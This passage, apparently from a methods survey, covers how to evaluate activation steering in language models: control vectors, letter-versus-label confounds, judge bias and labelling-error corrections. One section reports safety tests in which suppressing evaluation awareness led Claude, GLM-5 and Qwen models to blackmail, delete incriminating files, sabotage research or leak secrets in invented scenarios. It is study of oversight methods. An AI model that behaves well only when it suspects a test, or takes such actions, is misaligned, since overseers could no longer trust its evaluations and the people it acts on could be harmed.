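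Luo and colleagues conclude that the shuffled comparison can't serve as a comparison with unrelated directions, but they don't conclude that it is invalid. Its validity depends on a different assumption, that each pair's difference would be equally likely to point either way if the labels meant nothing. They kept the failed result because they had committed to the test beforehand. A researcher who saw only the p-value of 0.016 might think the intended contrast explained little of the effect, when in fact near copies of the tested vector had narrowly outperformed it.

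Control vectors that only partly resembled the tested vector also produced most of its effect. Those with a cosine of about 0.30 to the tested vector had 73% of its effect, those at about 0.49 had 85%, and those at about 0.90 had 97%. So the experiment gives good evidence that a broad range of directions is effective, but little evidence that this vector is the right one. These figures pool different kinds of control and cover one behaviour at one layer of one model, and Luo and colleagues measured the cosines only after seeing the main results.

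### Testing the label with other prompts

Luo and colleagues also varied the prompts, writing two versions of a question for each of 64 facts. The user asserts a wrong answer in the first version and the correct answer in the second. A more truthful model should do better on the first without doing worse on the second. They tested two models, scoring the answers in two ways. Steering improved the score in all four cases when the user was wrong, but reduced it in three of the four when the user was right, which suggests that steering made the models more willing to contradict people.

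When Luo and colleagues scored models' choices between answers, steering succeeded only in Qwen3-14B, and that success did not carry over to free text. Human raters found that steering made Qwen state the correct fact to a mistaken user only 1.6 percentage points more often. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which had failed on the choice scores, the increase was 17.2 points, with no loss when the user was right. An experimenter who tested one model on one measure could have reported either success or failure, depending on which model and measure they chose.

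For a positive claim, the SteerCheck audit requires researchers to fix the size of the push on neutral prompts and choose every coefficient from those prompts alone, so that nobody tunes the strength to the behaviour. They also record each control's cosine similarity with the tested vector and plot the effects against it. For each model and layer, they separately report the change in score, the comparison with controls, the effect of the reversed vector and the change in accuracy. For a negative claim, they must also report how closely any same-recipe controls resemble the tested vector, and insert vectors of known similarity to see what the test can detect.

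The second requirement for negative claims matters for Luo and colleagues' own verdict. They required the tested vector to beat the controls both on average and on the items where it did worst, measured by the seventh-lowest of the 128 effects. It failed the second test against all three kinds of control, but they don't know how often a sound vector would pass, and they call the result a failure to establish the claim rather than evidence against it. Passing is possible, since a vector for switching from English to French passed every test in both Qwen and DeepSeek, although neither result held under a slightly weaker assumption about signs.

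### Evaluation awareness in Claude

Controls have a practical use in safety testing. A model that recognises a test may behave better than in ordinary use, so developers have tried suppressing the internal representation of "this is an evaluation" to see whether behaviour gets worse.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes such a test with 100 honeypots, invented scenarios that give the model a chance to do something wrong, such as deleting incriminating files. Without steering, the model said in more than 80% of cases that it seemed to be in a test, and it never took a misaligned action. Anthropic then subtracted 14 vectors, one at a time, at every token. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as one describing the assistant as being tested in a simulated conversation and one describing it as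 simply having a conversation.

All the vectors reduced talk of testing, and some produced misaligned actions, up to 8–9% of the time. As controls, Anthropic subtracted ten random SAE features, which reduced talk of testing by less and produced no misaligned actions. Anthropic takes this as evidence against the idea that any strong enough push causes misalignment.

Random SAE features are a better control than vectors of random numbers because they are directions that the network's activations use. But Anthropic matched their length only to that of the other SAE features, and the vectors from prompt pairs kept their own varying lengths. The maximum of 8–9% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because if the labels meant nothing and all 24 vectors were alike, there would still be a 58% chance (14/24) that the largest effect came from one of the 14 tested vectors. The better evidence is that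 misaligned actions appeared with several tested vectors and with none of the controls.

Random-feature controls can't rule out the possibility that a vector mixes evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour. Anthropic considers this unlikely because neither the prompt pairs nor the texts that activate the SAE features refer to good or bad conduct. In one steered run, the model deleted the files without reasoning about it, whereas misaligned unsteered runs usually contain some reasoning. Anthropic suggests that steering may have led the model to take every available action without much thought, or may have impaired its reasoning.

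The effect also depended on the test. The rate of misaligned actions rose from zero to a few percent in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests. It adds that even the highest rate on the honeypots with steering was below the older Claude Sonnet 4's rate without steering, which was roughly 11%.

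Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a similar experiment with controls made from sentences unrelated to evaluation, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". Unlike random SAE features, these controls were made the same way as the tested vectors. Anthropic tested four evaluation vectors at all layers with a strength of 0.1, where 1 corresponds to the average activation length in the middle layer. This was about the highest strength at which garbled outputs remained negligible.

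In long conversations run by an automated auditor, subtracting the vector that distinguishes testing from conversation made Opus 4.6 moderately more cooperative with harmful instructions and misuse. The other three evaluation vectors and the controls had much smaller effects. In scenarios that gave the model a chance to sabotage research, frame someone for a crime or commit blackmail, misaligned behaviour stayed near zero whichever vector was subtracted. Accuracy on biology questions didn't change significantly, so Anthropic found no sign that the model was hiding knowledge.

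Steering did not fully suppress the model's awareness of being tested, which limits what those null results show. In the blackmail scenario, Anthropic used a second model to interpret Opus 4.6's activations and look for awareness that it did not put into words. Steering nearly eliminated stated awareness and substantially reduced unstated awareness, but unstated awareness remained fairly common. Anthropic gives two possible explanations for the audit result. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to assist with misuse in real use than it appeared in the tests, or considering whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same in real use.

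### Book placement and blackmail in GLM-5

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, repeated Anthropic's approach on GLM-5, an open-weight Chinese model, using the blackmail scenario. According to Smith's AI-generated news summary, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, one of the institute's controls contrasted placing a book on the bottom shelf with placing it on the top shelf. This vector changed the rate of blackmail about as much as an evaluation vector did. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while under steering towards the top shelf the model never blackmailed and often remarked that the scenario was a test.

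Effects did not always grow steadily with steering strength, and a single vector could make the model mention testing less often and also misbehave less often in outputs that didn't mention a test. The institute had checked mathematics and tool use to make sure steering wasn't ruining the model's general abilities, but such a check can't detect steering that leaves those abilities intact and still changes which of two actions the model takes.

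Nobody has explained the book vector's effect. It comes from a single pair of sentences, so accidental differences between them are not averaged out, and a contrast that seems irrelevant to a person may still be relevant to the network. The cosine between the book vector and the evaluation vector would show whether the two overlap, as it did for the controls in SteerCheck.

Smith's recommendation that developers rely less on unrelated sentences as a baseline, because they are not neutral, seems mistaken. The book vector served its purpose as a control by revealing that an irrelevant contrast can have an effect of this size. The mistake is to assume that one or two such controls will have effects near zero. With $m$ controls, the smallest p-value that counting can give is $1/(m+1)$, so a researcher needs at least 19 controls to reach 5% and 99 to reach 1%. The controls' effects can go in either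 direction, so the tested vector has to stand out from their spread and not just from their average.

The institute's reading is milder than the summary's headline. It still believes that Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real changes in behaviour under evaluation, but it wants more work before anyone relies on them. The GLM-5 result means we can't assume that control effects will be the same size from one model and scenario to another. It doesn't directly contradict the Opus 4.6 audits, where the controls had small effects, and Opus 4.6 almost never resorted to blackmail under any vector.

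Changing awareness without steering would give independent evidence. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that removing instructions to reflect on its own thinking from a model's system prompt (the text it receives before a conversation) eliminated awareness, even in capable models. If an unsteered model without those instructions misbehaved in the same way as a steered model, the steered model's misbehaviour would be less likely to be an accident of the vector.

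### Separating two meanings in one vector

An experiment on Qwen3.6-27B shows how a vector can combine two concepts. Researchers built the vector from 270 pairs of prompts. In one prompt of each pair, a script would check whether the answer was correct, and in the other, a person would rate its quality. Steering towards the script prompts by adding the vector at one layer made the model more willing to leak company secrets or cause a man's death in invented scenarios, and steering the other way made it less willing. In a blackmail scenario, however, steering towards the script prompts slightly improved the model's behaviour.

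The researchers see this as evidence that the model adopts a different persona when it expects automated grading, though they say they are unsure how to interpret it. They considered a narrower explanation, that the vector only changes what the model expects graders to reward. This could explain why the model tries harder to satisfy a grading rule, but they found it hard to see why a grading script would reward killing someone.

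The prompts change both who grades the answer and what the grader rewards. Another researcher separated the two with four kinds of prompt, combining a machine or human grader ($M$ or $H$) with a reward for correctness or quality ($C$ or $Q$). The evaluator and criterion directions are

$$e=\tfrac12\big[(MC-HC)+(MQ-HQ)\big],\qquad c=\tfrac12\big[(MC-MQ)+(HC-HQ)\big],$$

and they add up to $MC-HQ$, which is the original contrast. The researcher then removed from each direction the part that it shared with the other, and steered with what was left. Each cell below gives the result for a strength of −0.3, then for +0.3:

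| Vector | Death | Leak | Favouring the grading rule over a good answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 14%, 84% | 34%, 92% | 5, 32 |
| Evaluator only | 32%, 74% | 82%, 90% | 8, 30 |
| Criterion only | 22%, 92% | 38%, 92% | 11, 16 |
| Random | 54%, 36% | 94%, 48% | 17, 14 |

The part of the original vector concerning what the grader rewards produces most of the effect on leaking, while the part concerning who the grader is produces most of the effect on following the grading rule. Both parts affect the scenario involving a death. "Automated grading" is therefore too simple a label for what the original vector changes, and random controls would not have revealed this, however many were run.

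Reversing the random vector changed the leak rate by 46 points, compared with 58 for the original vector. At a strength of 0.1, reversing either vector changed it by 16 points. This was only one random vector, so many more need to be tested before the effect on leaking can be considered specific to grading. The evidence for a specific effect on following the grading rule is stronger, since the random vector changed rule-following by only 3 points, while the original changed it by 27.

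Evaluation awareness may need similar treatment. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* distinguishes between reasoning that the user is testing the model's ability and reasoning that the user is testing its limits. In Qwen3-32B, compliance was 24 to 46 points higher with the first kind than with the second, under every steering condition tested. A vector that suppresses both kinds could therefore raise or lower compliance, depending on which was more common. This might be one reason why *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the effect of steering test awareness varied between models. In that paper, steering Qwen3 towards unawareness doubled how often it carried out harmful tasks.

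### A model whose behaviour outside tests is known

No one knows how Claude or GLM-5 would have acted in the same scenario had it believed the scenario was real, so there is no correct answer to compare with the steered output. Hua and colleagues, in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, avoided this problem by training a model to behave differently in evaluation and deployment in a known way. They first trained it on documents stating that it writes Python type hints (notes in code about what kind of value a variable holds) during evaluation but not in deployment. The documents also stated that the model treats a particular cue as a sure sign of a test. They then trained the model further to reinforce its use of type hints in evaluation settings.

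The trained model wrote type hints more often in evaluation contexts than in deployment contexts. Steering made it behave as it does in deployment, even when the evaluation cue was present. Hua and colleagues built the steering vector from the original model, before this training, so the vector couldn't have picked up the link between evaluation and type hints from the examples used to create it. This makes it less likely that the vector suppressed type hints directly.

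Hua and colleagues conclude that steering could make safety evaluations more reliable. Their design has a known target, which the Claude tests lack, but it still needs control directions. Their model omits type hints in deployment, and steering that damaged its coding style in general could also remove them. A stronger version would train the model to do something extra in deployment, so that steering had to bring out a specific behaviour that random and unrelated vectors were unlikely to produce. It is also unclear how closely a harmless habit taught through documents resembles whatever evaluation awareness ordinary training produces.

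## Labelling outputs from steered and unsteered runs

Estimating the effect of steering requires an outcome label for every output, and two reasonable methods can label the same text differently. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu et al., 2026) studies what models do when a system prompt and a user give conflicting instructions. In one case, the system prompt told Llama 3.1 8B to begin with "Hello", while the user told it to begin with "Greetings" and explain photosynthesis. When steered towards the system prompt, the model wrote "Hello, I can't engage in conversation" and then gave a short explanation of photosynthesis. A program that checks the first word would count this as a success, one that searches for phrases like "I can't" would count it as a refusal, and a person would probably call it a poor answer.

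| Method | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | How probable a given token or answer is | Whether the model would write that answer or something else |
| Forced choice | Which listed option the model prefers | Preference for a symbol over its meaning, and behaviour in free text |
| Text matching | Whether certain words appear | The same behaviour in other words, and the same words without the behaviour |
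| Executable test | Whether the output parses, runs or satisfies a rule | Everything the test leaves out, such as whether the text answers the question |
| Judge | How a language model applies a rubric | Errors caused by the judge's own prompt or by hints about the arm |
| Human raters | How people apply a rubric | Rare behaviours, because people can read only so many outputs |

### Scoring long answers by their likelihood

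Token probabilities work best when a behaviour shows up in one token, such as "Mary" or "John". Behaviours such as writing in verse or giving honest criticism are spread over a whole answer. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) scores such answers by their likelihood and uses the scores to choose which attention heads to steer.

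They start with two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a request to answer "What is truth?" in prose and the same request for verse. They record the model's answer to each. Then they run the prose prompt with the output of one attention head, $z$, copied from the verse run, and calculate

$$S(z)=\log p(r_{\text{verse}}\mid \text{prose prompt},\, z\leftarrow z_{\text{verse}})-\log p(r_{\text{prose}}\mid \text{prose prompt},\, z\leftarrow z_{\text{verse}}),$$

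where $r_{\text{verse}}$ and $r_{\text{prose}}$ are the recorded answers. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so the model doesn't need to generate any new text.

Suppose an ordinary run gives log-probabilities of −120 for the verse and −80 for the prose, a difference of −40. If copying one head changes them to −110 and −85, the difference becomes −25, a shift of 15 towards the verse. The score $S$ is the difference after copying, −25. Ranking heads by $S$ gives the same order as ranking them by shift, because the ordinary run's difference is the same for every head. To get the size of the effect, that difference has to be subtracted from $S$.

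Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested the method on refusal, sycophancy and verse in three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters. Averaged over many steering strengths and numbers of heads, steering succeeded 40% of the time for heads chosen by the method, 34% for heads chosen by probes and 27% for heads chosen at random.

The likelihood score has limits as an outcome measure. It covers only two fixed texts, so it could miss a steered model that writes a completely different poem. It could also rise when steering ruins the model's writing, as long as the recorded verse loses less probability than the recorded prose. The score also depends on text length, since a change of 0.1 per token adds up to 10 over 100 tokens and 40 over 400. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used the score only to choose heads. They measured whether steering had worked by generating new answers and giving them to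 a judge.

### Reversing and replacing the answer symbols

In a forced-choice test, steering can change the answer by making the model more likely to choose a particular opinion or a particular letter. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* by keeping the steering vector fixed and changing which option each letter stood for.

Their main dataset describes behaviours that are taboo, normal or expected depending on the context. Cooking on a boat, for example, is expected of the chef and taboo for the engineer. They extracted difference-of-means vectors from four models using prompts in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They recorded the activations at the last token before the answer, where the activations may already reflect which letter the model is about to write. A vector from taboo to expected could therefore also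 be a vector from A to C.

If A and C swap meanings, the two possibilities predict opposite results. Suppose steering raises the log-probability of C by 3 and lowers that of A by 1. This is a shift of 4 towards "expected" with the original meanings, but towards "taboo" with the meanings reversed.

Gao and colleagues tested every assignment of the three labels to the three letters. The table shows the change in log-probability difference, averaged over four models and three pairs of labels, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of equal length.

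| Meaning of A, B, C | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the intended label |
|---|---:|---:|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo (reversed) | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

A researcher who used only the original assignment would have seen a shift of 4.63 and concluded that steering changed the models' judgement of social norms. But in every other assignment, most of the shift followed the assigned letter.

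They then replaced the letters with X, Y, Z or 1, 2, 3 and shuffled the order of the options. The vector still steered the model towards the symbol in the same place in its sequence (Z or 3 instead of C), and did so more strongly than towards the original line on the page. But the effect was much weaker, falling in Mistral 7B from 4.68 with the original letters to 0.97 with X, Y, Z and 0.32 with digits.

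The result didn't hold for every model or dataset. Across all combinations of meaning, symbol and order, Qwen 2.5 7B followed the intended label more than the symbol. On a dataset of actions labelled bad, ok or good, the four models on average also followed the label more. In that test, Gao and colleagues steered three of the models at about the halfway layer, rather than about three quarters of the way through, as in the main test. When they steered at the halfway layer in the main test, the label also had a slight lead, so the choice of layer may explain part of the difference.

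Extracting the vector before the model processed the answer options removed 98% of the letter effect, but the vector then had little effect on the intended label either. Averaging vectors from all six assignments worked better. The intended label then had a larger effect than the symbol in every model except Mistral, where the symbol's effect was still slightly larger. The test used the same six assignments as the averaged vector was built from, so the vector might do less well with a new answer format.

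Even a vector that passes this test may not affect free text. Gao and colleagues applied published steering vectors for three behaviours to two Llama 2 models and measured the results both ways. Three judges scored the free answers from 0 to 10:

| Behaviour | Forced choice, change in log-probability difference | Free answers, change in score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hallucination | +3.3 | +1.6 |
| Refusal | +3.3 | −0.1 |
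| Sycophancy | −0.5 | +1.1 |

The two columns use different scales and steering strengths, so only their signs are comparable. The refusal vector appears to work in forced choice but not in free answers, while the sycophancy vector appears to work only in free answers. The averages also hide differences between the models. Most of the increase in hallucination came from the larger model, and most of the increase in sycophancy came from the smaller one.

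### Outputs that pass a check without answering

Balp-Straffon and colleagues wrote automatic checks for 41 pairs of conflicting instructions, such as answering in JSON (a structured data format) or in plain English. The checks worked well on ordinary outputs. When a prompt contained only one of the two instructions, all eight models tested passed more than 94% of the time. But steering produced kinds of text that the checks couldn't handle.

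In one steering condition, 98.3% of the outputs were repetition loops, yet 27.6% of all outputs passed the checks for following the system prompt. Even if the other 1.7% all passed, more than nine in ten of the passes must have been loops.

Fluent text can also pass by mistake. In another case, the system prompt asked for the present tense, while the user asked for the past tense and for ways to save money. The steered model wrote "You will not be able to find any practical ways to save money" and continued similarly. The check counted any answer without past-tense verbs as present tense, so it passed a future-tense answer that contained no advice. Balp-Straffon and colleagues recommend checking for present-tense verbs directly. That would fix the tense error, but a present-tense answer with no useful content could still pass.

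They had already audited the 41 checks by reading outputs from the main benchmark, and had revised 19 of them. The benchmark involved no steering, which may be why they missed the future-tense error. An audit for a steering experiment should therefore include steered outputs, especially those that pass at high steering strengths.

Searching for refusal phrases has a similar weakness. A list containing "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI" counts a hesitant but helpful answer as a refusal, and it misses a model that changes the subject. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found lower success rates with a judge than with such a list. However, their judge also required answers to be fluent and relevant, so the gap doesn't measure how often the list mislabelled answers.

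### What a judge's prompt can add

A judge can recognise behaviour that a list of phrases would miss. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B separately whether each steered answer showed the concept, was relevant and was fluent. An answer counted as a success only if it received the top score on all three questions. One human annotator agreed with the resulting yes-or-no labels on 82% to 95% of outputs, depending on the question.

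For refusal and sycophancy, the judge answered the concept question by comparing two responses, and the steered one always came first. For example, the judge had to say whether Response 1 was more hesitant than Response 2. If the judge tends to favour the first response, some of the measured success would come from the order. This matters less for the main comparison between methods of choosing heads, because the steered response came first under every method. Randomising the order would remove the problem.

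Comparing a steered answer with the original also measures something different from labelling each one separately. The steered answer can be more hesitant and still comply in full. Estimating the average treatment effect on refusal requires the refusal rate in each arm, which a judgement of "more hesitant" doesn't provide.

### A labelling protocol

The following procedure works for human raters and, with small changes, for a judge.

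1. Write the rubric before the runs. It should define each label, settle borderline cases such as an apology followed by a full answer, and say what counts as incoherent. If researchers write it after reading steered outputs, they may fit the definition to the effect they hope to find.
2. Fix the judge's whole prompt, including its examples. Use the same prompt for both arms, with balanced examples of each label.
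3. Generate all the outputs, including those from control directions. Remove file names, coefficients and anything else that identifies the arm, give each output a random code, and shuffle the arms together.
4. Show the labeller one output at a time with its prompt, and without the arm or any earlier score.
5. Ask first whether the text is coherent. If it is, ask whether it shows the behaviour. Incoherent text gets its own label, separate from "behaviour absent".
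6. Have two people label the same outputs independently. A third person, who also doesn't know the arm, settles disagreements.
7. Reveal the arms only when the labels are final, and keep every output in the dataset.

The examples in a judge's prompt can strongly affect its labels. Ahmad and Ahmed J. (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, kept a set of answers about videos fixed and changed only the balance of "yes" and "no" examples shown to the judge. With mostly "yes" examples, the judge's acceptance rate rose by about 30 percentage points on one dataset and 20 on another. Mostly "no" examples did not cause a matching fall. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports a similar problem in a financial assistant, where adding one example of a four-point answer shifted the scores of unrelated answers. Using the same prompt for steered and unsteered runs prevents the examples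 from creating a false difference between them, but a judge that accepts almost everything can still miss a real difference.

Labellers shouldn't know whether an output came from a steered or unsteered run, because information about a text's origin can change its score. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) told LLM judges that a piece of work was their own or someone else's. For work of equal quality, judges gave higher scores when it was labelled as their own and lower scores when it was labelled as another's, whether or not the label was true. They didn't test the labels "steered" and "unsteered", but there is no reason to risk a similar bias. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines a related danger, that a score left in the judge's context influences the next one. Starting a new conversation for each output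 avoids this.

A label may influence a judge's verdict without being mentioned in the judge's explanation. *The Silent Judge* (2025) proposes testing for this by attaching labels such as "expert" or "human" to answers, then checking whether the verdicts change and whether the explanations mention the labels.

Labellers who aren't told which outputs were steered may still recognise steered text, for example because it repeats itself. Researchers can check for this by asking labellers to guess whether each output was steered after they label it. If the guesses are much better than chance, the labels are less trustworthy, particularly on borderline outputs.

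Percentage agreement between two labellers can look high because one label is common, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each labeller assigned labels at random but at their usual rates. Suppose two people label 60 outputs. Both see the behaviour in 14, neither sees it in 38, and each sees it in 4 where the other does not. They agree on 52 of 60, so $p_o=87\%$. Each sees the behaviour in 18 outputs, or 30%, so $p_e=0.3^2+0.7^2=58\%$ and $\kappa=0.68$.

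Gao and colleagues followed most of this procedure for 180 of their free answers. Two volunteers each scored the answers in a different shuffled order, without seeing the model, the coefficient or the judges' scores. One of the study's authors, who also couldn't see the condition, settled the 17 answers on which the volunteers differed by at least three points. A version of kappa for ordered scores was 0.92 between the volunteers and 0.93 between the judges and the final human scores. Agreement on refusal was weaker, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between judges and people, so high agreement over several behaviours doesn't guarantee high agreement on each one.

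Some labels are harder to agree on. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three people whether passages from stories were main events, and their kappa was only 0.54. A language model that wasn't told the condition labelled the events in the steered stories. Its labels agreed fairly well with the human majority on a sample of unsteered stories, but no one checked its labels on steered ones. Agreement needs to be checked in each condition because a labeller that makes more mistakes on steered text can create or hide an effect, as the next section shows with formulas.

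### Why dropping incoherent outputs can bias the estimate

Outputs that make no sense are hard to label for the behaviour, but discarding them can bias the comparison because steering affects which outputs make no sense. Suppose a researcher runs 100 prompts in each arm. The same 20 prompts lead to refusals in both, and steering garbles 40 of the other 80 answers. Discarding the garbled answers raises the steered refusal rate from 20% to 33%, even though steering caused no new refusals.

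| | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---:|---:|
| Refused | 20 | 20 |
| Answered | 80 | 40 |
| Incoherent | 0 | 40 |
| Refusal rate, all outputs | 20% | 20% |
| Refusal rate, incoherent outputs dropped | 20% | 33% |

Dropping the incoherent outputs makes steering appear to raise the refusal rate by 13 percentage points, although steering caused no refusals. Refusals are a larger share of the remaining outputs only because steering made some ordinary answers incoherent. Statisticians call this post-treatment bias, which *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation* (2025) defines as bias from conditioning on variables that come after the treatment.

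In this example, dropping the same 40 prompts from both arms leaves 20 refusals out of 60 in each. The measured effect is then zero, which is correct for those 60 prompts but may not apply to the other 40, because steering determined which prompts were kept.

When tokens are sampled randomly, dropping pairs can give a misleading comparison even for the prompts that remain. Suppose each of 100 prompts has a 50% chance of refusal in either arm, and steering garbles half of the compliant answers but none of the refusals. On average, the steered arm has 50 refusals, 25 coherent answers and 25 incoherent outputs. After the researcher drops those 25 prompts from both arms, the refusal rate is 50/75, or 67%, in the steered arm and still about 50% in the unsteered one, even though steering caused no refusals.

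Balp-Straffon and colleagues handled the repetition loops by counting only unbroken outputs in both the numerator and the denominator of the compliance rate. By this measure, their best steering vector raised compliance with the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0%. Excluding broken outputs probably changed this result little, because repetition became severe only at higher steering strengths, but readers need the number of excluded outputs to judge that. Dividing the number of compliant, unbroken outputs by the total number of outputs would avoid the problem.

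Feldman and colleagues removed every steered text that a judge called invalid before they calculated the feature scores described earlier. Those scores include coherence, so a feature that produced many invalid texts could still look coherent on the rest. For their simulated experiments, they kept only original texts that yielded both a strong and a weak version of the feature, which balanced the two groups but limited the results to such texts.

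Outputs can also be left out of the score because the model declines to answer. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) studies this in a test of social stereotypes where "unknown" is one of the options. If steering changes how often the model chooses "unknown", a bias score calculated only from the answered questions is based on different questions in the steered and unsteered runs.

Broken outputs that are kept in the analysis still need a scoring rule. Jung and colleagues steered models with a direction from a probe that predicts whether the next event in a story will be social, that is, one that changes the relations between characters. They measured the share of a story's events that were social, and scored a story with no events as zero. In OLMo 3.1 32B, steering towards social events at the highest strength raised this share by 26 percentage points, even though 7 of the 100 stories had no events.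 Steering the other way lowered it by 33 points, with only one such story.

In a pilot with Gemma 4 31B, the same rule gave a misleading result. At the second-highest strength, every output was degenerate and contained no events, so the share of social events fell by 23.7 points whether the model was steered toward or away from them. A researcher who steered only away from social events and checked only the score would have reported a large success. Jung and colleagues avoided this mistake by requiring the two directions to have opposite effects and by reporting the number of degenerate outputs.

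They also looked at the OLMo stories whose random seed had produced at least one event in each of the four conditions: unsteered, steered in each direction, and steered with a random vector. This left 96 seeds at one strength and 92 at the next, and the order of the conditions didn't change. They caution that steering affected which seeds entered this subset, so the subset can't replace the analysis of all outputs or count as an independent check on that analysis.

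The safest report gives the count of each label in each arm, out of all outputs in that arm. In the refusal example, steering left the refusal rate unchanged, lowered the rate of coherent answers by 40 percentage points and raised the rate of incoherent text by 40. Readers can then see that steering damaged the answers without increasing refusals.

Researchers can still study a subset if they choose it without looking at the steered outputs. Gao and colleagues' models were right only about half the time with three options, so they worried that the models might not understand the reassigned letters. They selected 309 pairs of prompts that an unsteered model answered correctly under all six assignments, and steering still followed the symbol more than the label. Steering couldn't have influenced the selection, so the comparison is fair for prompts that the models understood.

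## Correcting the estimate for labelling errors

Even if a judge labels 90% of outputs correctly, the estimated treatment effect can be badly wrong. How wrong it is depends on which outputs the judge mislabels, and especially on whether it makes the same mistakes in both arms. If researchers know how often the judge errs, they can correct the estimate, but the corrected estimate will have a wider confidence interval.

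### From the true rate to the observed rate

Let $\theta$ be the true share of outputs in one arm that show the behaviour, and let $Se$ and $Sp$ be the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The judge correctly marks a share $Se$ of the outputs with the behaviour and wrongly marks a share $1-Sp$ of those without it. The observed rate is therefore

$$p = Se\,\theta + (1-Sp)(1-\theta).$$

Suppose the true rates are 20% without steering and 40% with it, and that sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. The judge reports

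$$0.9\times0.2+0.1\times0.8=26\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9\times0.4+0.1\times0.6=42\%,$$

so an effect of 20 percentage points appears as 16. Subtracting one observed rate from the other shows why:

$$p_1-p_0=(Se+Sp-1)(\theta_1-\theta_0).$$

The factor $Se+Sp-1$ is 0.8 here. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to the behaviour. As long as the factor is positive and the same in both arms, labelling errors shrink the measured effect but can't reverse it or create one where none exists.

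Solving the first equation for the true rate gives

$$\theta=\frac{p+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model judges. In the example, the correction recovers 20% from $(0.26-0.1)/0.8$ and 40% from $(0.42-0.1)/0.8$.

### When the judge errs differently in each arm

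Suppose steering makes answers more hesitant without causing any refusals. The true refusal rate is 20% in both arms, but the judge mistakes some hesitant answers for refusals, and its specificity falls from 90% to 80% in the steered arm. The observed rates are then 26% and

$$0.9\times0.2+0.2\times0.8=34\%,$$

a false effect of 8 points. More prompts would only make the false effect look more certain.

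Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, separates the two kinds of distortion. With subscripts for the arms, the observed effect is

$$p_1-p_0=(Se_0+Sp_0-1)(\theta_1-\theta_0)+(Se_1-Se_0)\,\theta_1-(Sp_1-Sp_0)(1-\theta_1).$$

The first term is the shrunken true effect. The other two come from the difference in accuracy, and they can outweigh a small true effect. In Schultzberg's example, a change to a product raises the true rate of good outputs by 2 points, to 65%. The judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% on the old version, but its sensitivity is 3 points lower on the new one, so the observed effect is −0.25 points.

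An automatic scorer can have high overall accuracy and still misestimate the difference between two conditions. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, then compared how often different follow-up prompts led them to make unsupported claims. An automatic scorer agreed with a reference labeller on 92% of 288 responses, but the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flagged ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across the six kinds of prompt. On 300 matched cases, a prompt expressing certainty in the model's knowledge raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral prompt using the scorer's labels, and by 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero, using the reference labels. The reference labeller was itself a language model, so the smaller figure isn't necessarily the true one.

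A medical simulation, in which the true treatment effect is known, shows the same thing. In *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026) used an AI model's predictions in place of patients' outcomes. The outcome depended on two variables, and treatment changed only one of them. When the model had poor information about the variable that treatment changed, the estimated effect was off by 0.53. The error was 0.01 when the model had equally poor information about the other variable, even though the predictions explained about 51% of the variation in outcomes in both cases.

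Steering studies often report a single accuracy figure for their judge. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), the judge agreed with a human on 248 of 250 randomly chosen answers, or 99.2%. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) reports 94%, with separate figures for each label. If the arms are the same size and every error pushes the effect in the same direction, the effect shifts by twice the overall error rate. In this worst case, an error rate of 0.8% shifts the effect by 1.6 percentage points, and one of 6% shifts it by 12.

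The choice of outputs to check also matters. A researcher who reads only the outputs marked positive will not find the ones the judge missed. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, describes a model that labelled job advertisements as remote or not and tended to miss the better-paid remote jobs. A check of its precision, the share of its positive labels that were right, found no problem, but the estimated pay gap was nearly 40% too small. Deliberately selecting difficult outputs also distorts the accuracy figures. For the neutral prompt in Crayton's study, the scorer's precision was 67% in a sample with many hard cases and 96% in a balanced one.

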